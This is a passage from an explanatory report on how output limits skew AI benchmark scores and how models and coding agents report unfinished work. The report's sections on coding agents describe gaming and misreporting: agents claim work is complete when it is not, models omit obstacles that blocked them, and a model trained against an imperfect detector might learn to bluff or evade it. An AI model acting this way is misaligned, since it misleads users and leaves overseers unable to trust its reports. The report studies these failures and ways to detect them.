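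Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs were cut off before the reasoning finished. For Qwen3-8B, a rule that took the last single capital letter as the answer found one in nearly all of the unfinished outputs, and 42% of them counted as correct. Random guessing among four options would get 25%. For Qwen3-32B, the best rule searched for phrases instead. It found no valid answer in 31% of the unfinished outputs and a correct one in 37%.

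In their method, the researchers give the output back to the model and ask for the answer. With this method, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, and the three Qwen models ranked in order of size. Only 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's outputs were unfinished, so at least 2.2 points of the five-point gain must have come from finished answers in a format the software didn't recognize.

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reports a score of 34.0% on GSM8K for a small DeepSeek model and warns that the score "measures the instrument", meaning the test setup. Cochran attributes the low score to a 600-token limit on the reasoning. But in a preliminary sample, about 87% of the model's GSM8K traces fit within that limit, so it can't explain most of the wrong answers. A second limit, of 150 tokens, may matter more. It applied to the short continuations from which the study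 took its answers. The study used the last number in each continuation, a rule that can return $900 for the school bus problem.

Cochran also shows that truncation doesn't always explain a pattern in test results. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B was right more often when its uncertainty had fallen further during the reasoning, with a correlation of 0.41. Truncated traces could have produced this pattern by being both uncertain and wrong. But when Cochran raised the limit from 600 to 1,280 tokens, the truncation rate fell from 36% to 3.2%, while the correlation didn't weaken and accuracy stayed at 50.5%. Rerunning a test with a larger limit is therefore better than assuming how the limit affected the results.

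### The same cap affects some tests more than others

The same token limit can cut off many more runs on one dataset than on another. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave eight open models 32,768 tokens per answer on five benchmarks. On MATH-500, between 0.08% and 0.88% of each model's runs hit the limit. On AIME problems, the range was 0.28% to 11.39%, with the reasoning models at the upper end.

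An average over several datasets can hide a high rate of cut-off runs on one of them. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B hit the limit in about 1.2% of its runs overall but in 9.2% of its AIME runs. Its AIME score was 72.2%, so a larger limit could have raised it to at most 81.4% if the finished runs stayed the same. On MATH-500, where it scored 95.7%, it could have gained at most about half a point.

Which datasets are most affected also depends on the model's settings. At high effort, the stored gpt-oss-20b runs hit the limit in 17% of attempts at AIME 2024 and 56% of attempts at HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. At low effort, they hit it in 5% of AIME attempts and almost no HMMT attempts.

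The median trace length doesn't show how many runs are long enough to be cut off either. In Cochran's MATH-500 test, the median was about 470 tokens at limits of 512, 600 and 1,280, while the truncation rate fell from 45% to 3.2% as the limit rose.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed beyond a certain difficulty. They took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes

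2ⁿ − 1 moves

The models had to write out every move, which meant 127 moves for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes ten tokens, the answer alone needs about 10,000 tokens for ten disks and 330,000 for fifteen. A model could have the right method and still have too few tokens to write the solution.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised this objection the same month. It reports that Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and other models did very well on the fifteen-disk Tower of Hanoi when they were asked for a short program that prints the moves, and that they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. It also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move is easy to work out. A puzzle with a shorter solution may require much more searching.

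The comment describes its own test as preliminary, and the test changes the task to writing a program. That program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may have memorized it. Writing it shows that the model can produce the procedure, but not that it could carry out thousands of steps without a mistake, which Apple's test also required.

Later tests suggest that output limits explain only part of the collapse. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi. At ten tokens a move, that is enough to write out the solution for up to eleven disks. None of the answers hit the limit, and the study concludes that tokens were not the main constraint.

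*BeyondBench* (2025) includes an example of the kind of mistake that a larger output budget wouldn't fix. Qwen3-4B, with reasoning off, made an illegal move at step 23 of the seven-disk puzzle. It then made more invalid moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the shortest solution takes 127. This is a single run of a very small model.

A failing score can be ambiguous even when the run didn't hit the limit, because a model can also cut its own answer short. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models tend to write shorter, incomplete solutions once the puzzle becomes hard enough. The model may have lost track of the disks, or it may have avoided writing thousands of lines. A scorer that only checks whether the final position is correct gives zero in both cases, and also when the answer hits the limit. To tell these three cases apart, the evaluator has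 to record why each answer ended and where the first illegal move was.

Output limits are therefore a good explanation for failures at fifteen disks but not at seven. All of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so the number of disks at which those models failed is weak evidence about current models.

### Grading the files an unfinished coding run leaves behind

A coding agent changes files as it works, so an evaluator can grade the files as they stand when the agent reaches its limit. Suppose an agent with a 60-minute limit fixes a bug in minute 58 and is still running a last check when time runs out. An evaluator who grades the files would count the bug as fixed, but one who requires a formal submission would not.

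Benchmarks from late 2026 handle cut-off runs differently. *RepoClean* (2026) tests whether agents can remove obsolete code. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) is a set of tests for small coding agents, and *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) checks whether agents follow a project's rules. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives an agent twenty requests in a row on the same code.

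| Benchmark | Limits | A run that reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|
| *RepoClean* | 60 minutes; context window | Graded on the files left behind |
| *Contain, Conform, Compare* | Five minutes; number of tool calls | Graded on the files; if unsolved, the limit is recorded |
| *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* | 60 minutes | Unresolved if the grader returns no verdict |
| *BOBA* | Two hours of tool time; context window | Current request graded, then the whole chain scores 0 |

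Grading the files rewards agents that keep their work in a usable state, which matters if a real user would receive those files. It can also credit a change the agent hadn't checked and might have undone. The BOBA rule suits a user who needs all twenty changes, but it gives an agent that runs out of time on the last request the same zero as one that fails the first.

The grader can run out of time too. If RepoClean's final tests take more than 30 minutes, they all count as failed, even if the agent did nothing wrong. The benchmark still reports how much of the obsolete code the agent deleted.

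A single study can also handle missing results in two ways. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* counted 61 of its 8,000 runs as failures because they had no verdict from the functional tests. In 36 runs, the agent left a Python file that software couldn't parse, and the study treated the affected rule checks as missing. These runs are too few to change the averages much, but with a tighter limit the choice of method could matter a great deal.

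### Why a capped test can understate dangerous abilities

Governments and AI companies test whether models can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks. In these tests, a falsely low score is more serious than a falsely high one, because it could lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs. Someone who misuses the model may also spend far more on tokens than the evaluator did.

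The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular examined this question in March 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings.

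The limit doesn't affect all tasks equally. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵏ, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

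The token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about two hours to about fourteen. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. For example, a trend that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months if it were 60% steeper.

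The fourteen-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in AISI's suite takes twelve hours. AISI reports that two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens. For those models, the difficulty of the tasks limits the estimate more than the token budget does.

Larger budgets don't always help. AISI notes that METR's results on some software tasks may not show the same steady gains. In a 2025 discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a commenter who had helped with the tests said that METR had set its limit of 2 million tokens high enough not to hold models back, but that this might be out of date. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr writes that a single attempt typically levels off, and that much of the gain from spending more comes from making several attempts.

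A limit on turns or time can also make a curve level off. McFadyen and colleagues point out that such a limit may stop the agent before it can use the extra tokens. The evaluator would then see no benefit from a larger token budget and could mistake the effect of that limit for the limit of the model's ability.

### What to report with a score

These cases suggest four things that readers need in order to interpret a score:

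- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and whether a run may finish after crossing one;
- the truncation rate for each model and dataset;
- how the evaluator scored unfinished runs, including any rule for finding answers in the text;
- the score at several budgets, with the tokens that the runs actually used.

Althoubi recommends the second because a combined figure hides which datasets the limit matters for. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. The results then show what almost anyone could do with a model on a small budget and what a well-funded group could do on a large one.

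Testing at many budgets is expensive but not prohibitively so. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, although an evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular suggests using the cost per success to choose a budget. For example, if a run costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time with a small budget, $10 and 30% with a larger one, and $20 and 35% with the largest, the cost per success is $40, $33 and $57 respectively. The middle budget is the cheapest per success, but an evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do would still need the largest.

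Many evaluators report the score at which the curve levels off. METR (2026) notes that this point doesn't exist if the curve keeps rising, and describes the alternative of fixing a target score and reporting the budget needed to reach it. That works only for models that can reach the target. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, evaluators should report it as a lower bound.

Describing the gpt-oss-20b result only as "61.6% with a 4,000-token budget" would mislead almost any reader. A usable description would add that the model could finish the attempt that crossed the limit, that it used 18,729 tokens on average, and that the 32% of cases without a finished answer counted as wrong.

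## How should a model or agent report that it did not finish?

In a good report of unfinished work, the software around the model records that a limit ended the run, which it can detect with certainty. The model adds what the software can't detect, such as which results it checked, what remains and how sure it is. But programs often keep the model's text and drop the field that marks it as cut off, and agents often describe partial work as complete.

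### What the software knows for certain

When a model stops writing, the provider's response includes a field that gives the reason. OpenAI returns a status and, if the response is incomplete, a separate reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop reasons. Google's *Gemini Interactions API* documents a status for each request, and the beta version of the interface adds another for token budgets.

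| Provider | Model finished | Output cap reached | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "completed" | "incomplete", with the reason "max_output_tokens" | Full context window: same status and reason |
| Anthropic | "end_turn" | "max_tokens" | Full context window: "model_context_window_exceeded". Ten rounds of tools on Anthropic's servers: "pause_turn" |
| Google | "completed" | "incomplete" | Token budget: "budget_exceeded", in the beta version only |

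These differences affect what a developer should do next. Anthropic distinguishes a full context window from a reached output cap, but OpenAI gives the same reason for both. A developer who sees that reason and raises the cap will make no progress if the window was full. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* is similarly ambiguous because it uses one value for both a natural stop and a stop sequence, which is text the developer has chosen to end the output.

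None of these values counts as an error. Anthropic explains that a stop reason comes with a successful response, while errors cover failed requests, such as those over a rate limit. Code that checks only for errors will therefore treat a truncated response as normal.

A normal stop reason doesn't guarantee an answer either. Claude sometimes returns an empty response with "end_turn", typically after a tool result, because it treats its turn as complete. Sending the same conversation again doesn't help. Anthropic recommends fixing the message format first and, as a last resort, adding a new message to prompt the model to continue.

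### What the model can see of its budget

The stop reason appears only after the model has stopped writing, so the model can't mention it in that response. A model can report that its budget is running low only if it can see a countdown while it works.

Anthropic's task budget, described earlier, provides a countdown, but a model that reported it as the cost of the job would be wrong. The countdown includes each piece of text only once, when the model first reads or writes it. In Anthropic's example, a security audit with a budget of 100,000 tokens takes three requests. The model writes 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, so 19,000 count against the budget. However, the developer's program resends the conversation with every request, which adds up to about 20,800 input tokens. The provider therefore processes almost 36,000 tokens of input and output, although it charges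 less for cached text.

Anthropic's list has no stop reason for a used-up task budget. If the model wraps up because the countdown is near zero, the log would presumably show "end_turn", the same value as for a finished task. The harness should therefore also record how much of the budget was left.

If the harness replies with a tool result, the old countdown continues, but a new message such as "Continue" gives the model a fresh budget. A harness that sends "Continue" automatically could therefore use several times as many tokens as the developer intended. The smallest task budget is 20,000 tokens, so developers can't use this countdown to pace shorter jobs.

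The older context countdown for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 measured space in the context window, not the amount of work the developer was willing to pay for. Anthropic gave those models the size of the window at the start and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used.

### How the signal gets lost

Many programs read only the response text. OpenAI's and Google's software libraries make this easy by offering the text as a separate field. In the forum post *Responses API* (2026), a developer describes an incomplete response that contained only reasoning. The text field was empty, so the user saw a blank answer.

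*Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API* describes an application that waited for text that never arrived. The developers found the cause from the token counts rather than the status, when they noticed that every stalled response had used exactly 2,048 output tokens.

Sometimes the finish reason field never reaches the application. The 2025 forum post *Gemini 2.5 API bug* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no finish reason when it hit the limit while thinking, although Gemini 2.0 Flash did return one at its limit. In *Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down*, a reply suggests that software between the model and the application may not have forwarded the field. These posts don't show how often this happens.

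A truncated text that happens to stop at the end of a sentence may be easier to miss than a blank answer, so Anthropic advises adding a notice to truncated text. But the same guide's sample code for continuing a cut-off response makes up to three requests, joins the pieces and returns only the text. If the third piece also hits the cap, or the context window fills up, the code returns an unfinished text with no notice. A developer who copies this code should return the last stop reason along with the text.

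The harness described in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* makes an unfinished run harder to miss. It labels each result as a success or an error, with separate error labels for the turn limit and the spending limit. Only successful results include the final text. When a single-request run hits a limit, the harness also raises an error in the developer's program. Every result includes a session ID, so the developer can resume the work.

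However, "success" here means only that the loop ended because the model wrote a response without calling a tool. The harness doesn't check whether the task is done. Claude Fable 5 occasionally ends its turn by saying what it will do next, and the harness would presumably label such a run a success.

The risk grows when an agent delegates part of a task to a subagent. In Anthropic's harness, only the subagent's final response returns to the agent that started it. Unless the harness attaches a status, that agent has to judge from the response text whether the work is complete.

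### What coding agents get wrong in their reports

The software can't verify whether an agent's account of its work is accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined such accounts in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the record of the agent's work contradicts or doesn't support it.

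The researchers began with 1,221 passages that an earlier study had labeled as inaccurate self-reports. They kept those in which the user objected and the agent then admitted or corrected the problem, and could classify 339 claims. The most common of their eleven types, with 110 claims, was overstated completeness, where the agent said that something was complete or correct throughout but a required part was missing or still faulty.

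These 110 claims are about a third of the classified mistakes, not a third of all agent work. The researchers chose only claims already known to have a problem. Their method also favors mistakes that users noticed and agents acknowledged.

To see how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim of any type, and 100 contained two or more. Even this rate can't be generalized, because the developers had all chosen to share their logs from public projects, and the collection may underrepresent sessions whose results they abandoned. Yang and colleagues also didn't separate runs that hit a limit from those that didn't, so their data can't show whether running out of budget makes reports less accurate.

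Agents often made these mistakes after doing real work. In one case, a user wanted dropdown menus for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form and the server code, the build passed, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used text boxes. In another case, the agent's code passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user had asked for was still missing.

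Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded model and tool time (median 5.6). Some of that time was spent finishing the work rather than correcting the report.

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Yet they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so an agent's reporting can get worse even as its other behavior improves. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Developers who use these models in another harness may need to write similar instructions.

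### What the published rules ask for

In their published rules for model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a misleading account of unfinished work as a form of dishonesty. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. It should also avoid responses that a token limit will interrupt, which favors a short, complete answer over a longer, incomplete one.

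Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. If an obstacle such as a failed test or a denied permission blocks the work, Claude may simply report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified. The constitution says this is better than bypassing a safeguard, and that Claude should take care to avoid motivated reasoning toward conclusions that would let it finish some version of the task.

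These documents describe what the companies want, and the examples above show that models don't always do it. A model also can't follow these rules if a hard limit stops it mid-sentence, so the harness has to leave room for a report or write one itself.

### Training a model to admit failure

Training can push a model the other way. If a grader believes convincing claims of success, a model that hasn't finished earns more by saying that it has. Suppose a false claim of success earns 1 if it passes and −λ if a checker catches it, which happens with probability d. If admitting failure earns a, then honesty pays when

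a > (1 − d) − d × λ

If a checker catches 87% of false claims, but the model is neither penalized when caught nor rewarded for honesty, a false claim earns 0.13 on average and an admission of failure earns 0. The model would learn to bluff even though the checker is fairly good. A penalty above about 0.15 for each caught claim would reverse this, and so would a reward above 0.13 for admitting failure.

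Such rewards can also make a model report failure too often. Suppose the checker is perfect, a correct claim of success earns 1 point, a false one loses 1 point, and any admission of failure earns 0.2. If the model estimates that its work has a probability p of being right, claiming success has an expected reward of p − (1 − p). This is less than 0.2 whenever p is below 0.6, so the model would report failure even on work that is 59% likely to be right. A better reward would let the model report what it had done and how likely the work was to be right.

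According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used rewards of this general kind, giving GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In one test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. The older o3 model still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, 4.8% of o3's responses were deceptive, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The two models differ in many ways, so this training may not explain the whole improvement.

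Another approach is to ask for a separate self-report. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 answer a request and then write a "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model didn't lose any reward by admitting a shortcut.

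In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That percentage is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 22% of the violations. Training improved the honesty of the confessions only modestly. A confession comes after the answer and needs its own tokens, so a run that has used its whole budget can't produce one.

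### Checking a report against the record

A harness that has a record of the agent's actions can check the agent's report against it instead of trusting the report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the commands and results that came before it. They guided the detector with the types of mistake they had found, and compared it with the same model asked only to find unfaithful claims.

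| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

The detector also flagged 2.2% of the accurate claims. A typical report in the test contained about six claims that the researchers could judge. If the errors are independent, a report with six accurate claims would have a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. In one false alarm, the detector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally does this, but the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward. An agent trained to avoid such alarms might use part of its budget on unnecessary checks.

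A model could also avoid false claims by saying very little, but that would hide real progress, and the next agent might redo the work. For example, one agent reported adding an explanatory label in seven places, although one of them, a button on a chart, didn't have it yet. The right correction is to say that the button still needs the label instead of withdrawing the whole claim.

Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this with an overstated, an accurate and an overly hedged report on the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get a high score for the report. They warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it. They haven't tested whether this kind of feedback makes reports more accurate without reducing how much work the agent gets done.

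### A partial report for the gym

Yang and colleagues recommend that a claim of success name the thing it applies to, the conditions of the check, the evidence and what remains unverified. The gym migration described earlier shows how this could work for an unfinished task. The agent has activated 2,000 subscriptions with the new billing service, but hasn't canceled the old ones. The harness has kept some tokens in reserve, so the agent can write a short report:

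| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Incomplete. The token budget ran out after step two of three. No tool call was still running. | Harness |
| Completed steps | Copied the details of 2,000 members. Sent 2,000 activation requests, and the new service accepted them all. | Model, with links to the log |
| Unverified claims | All 2,000 new subscriptions are active. The agent looked up 50 at random, and all 50 were active. | Model |
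| Changes left in place | Members have active subscriptions with both services, and both will charge them on March 1. The new service has sent welcome emails. | Model, checked by the harness |
| Next safe step | Compare the new service's list of active subscriptions with the member list. Don't send the activations again. | Model |

The program that receives the report should treat each field differently.

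The report should give the task's **status** first, and the harness should supply it because the model might call unfinished work finished. In this case, the program keeps the task open and holds back any job that depends on it, such as closing the gym's account with the old service.

**Completed steps** tell the program what not to repeat. It should confirm them in the log before it resumes.

**Unverified claims** need a check before the program acts on them. Even though all 50 of the subscriptions checked were active, up to about 6% of all the subscriptions could still be inactive (95% confidence), which would affect roughly 115 members. If the program canceled the old subscriptions now, those members might be left without one. For a single answer, this field could contain the model's confidence, which the program could use to apply the break-even rule for withheld answers.

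**Changes left in place** show how urgent the problem is. The program should alert someone well before March 1 and should postpone the first charge if the new service allows it. The gym may also need to explain the welcome emails to its members.

**The next safe step** is only a suggestion. The agent may have misunderstood the situation, or text planted in something it read may have influenced it. The program can run the suggested comparison automatically because the comparison changes nothing. Canceling or deactivating subscriptions should require advance permission or a person's approval. If the comparison finds all 2,000 subscriptions active, continuing is more likely to work, so it could take less work than undoing the migration.

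An agent could write the report early if it expected to run out of budget, but agents usually underestimate how much they still need. The harness therefore needs a way to report without the agent's help. If no tokens are left, it can fill in the status and list the tool calls with their results. It should mark a call with no recorded result as "unknown" instead of "failed", so that the program checks the billing service before trying that call again.

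A forced answer to a single question needs much less. For the school bus problem, the harness could record that the limit cut off the reasoning, and the model could answer "$900, assuming that three buses have enough seats". Because the assumption is stated, a program can test it and catch the mistake that the format check missed. Three buses with 40 seats each have 120 seats, too few for 130 pupils, so the program rejects the answer.
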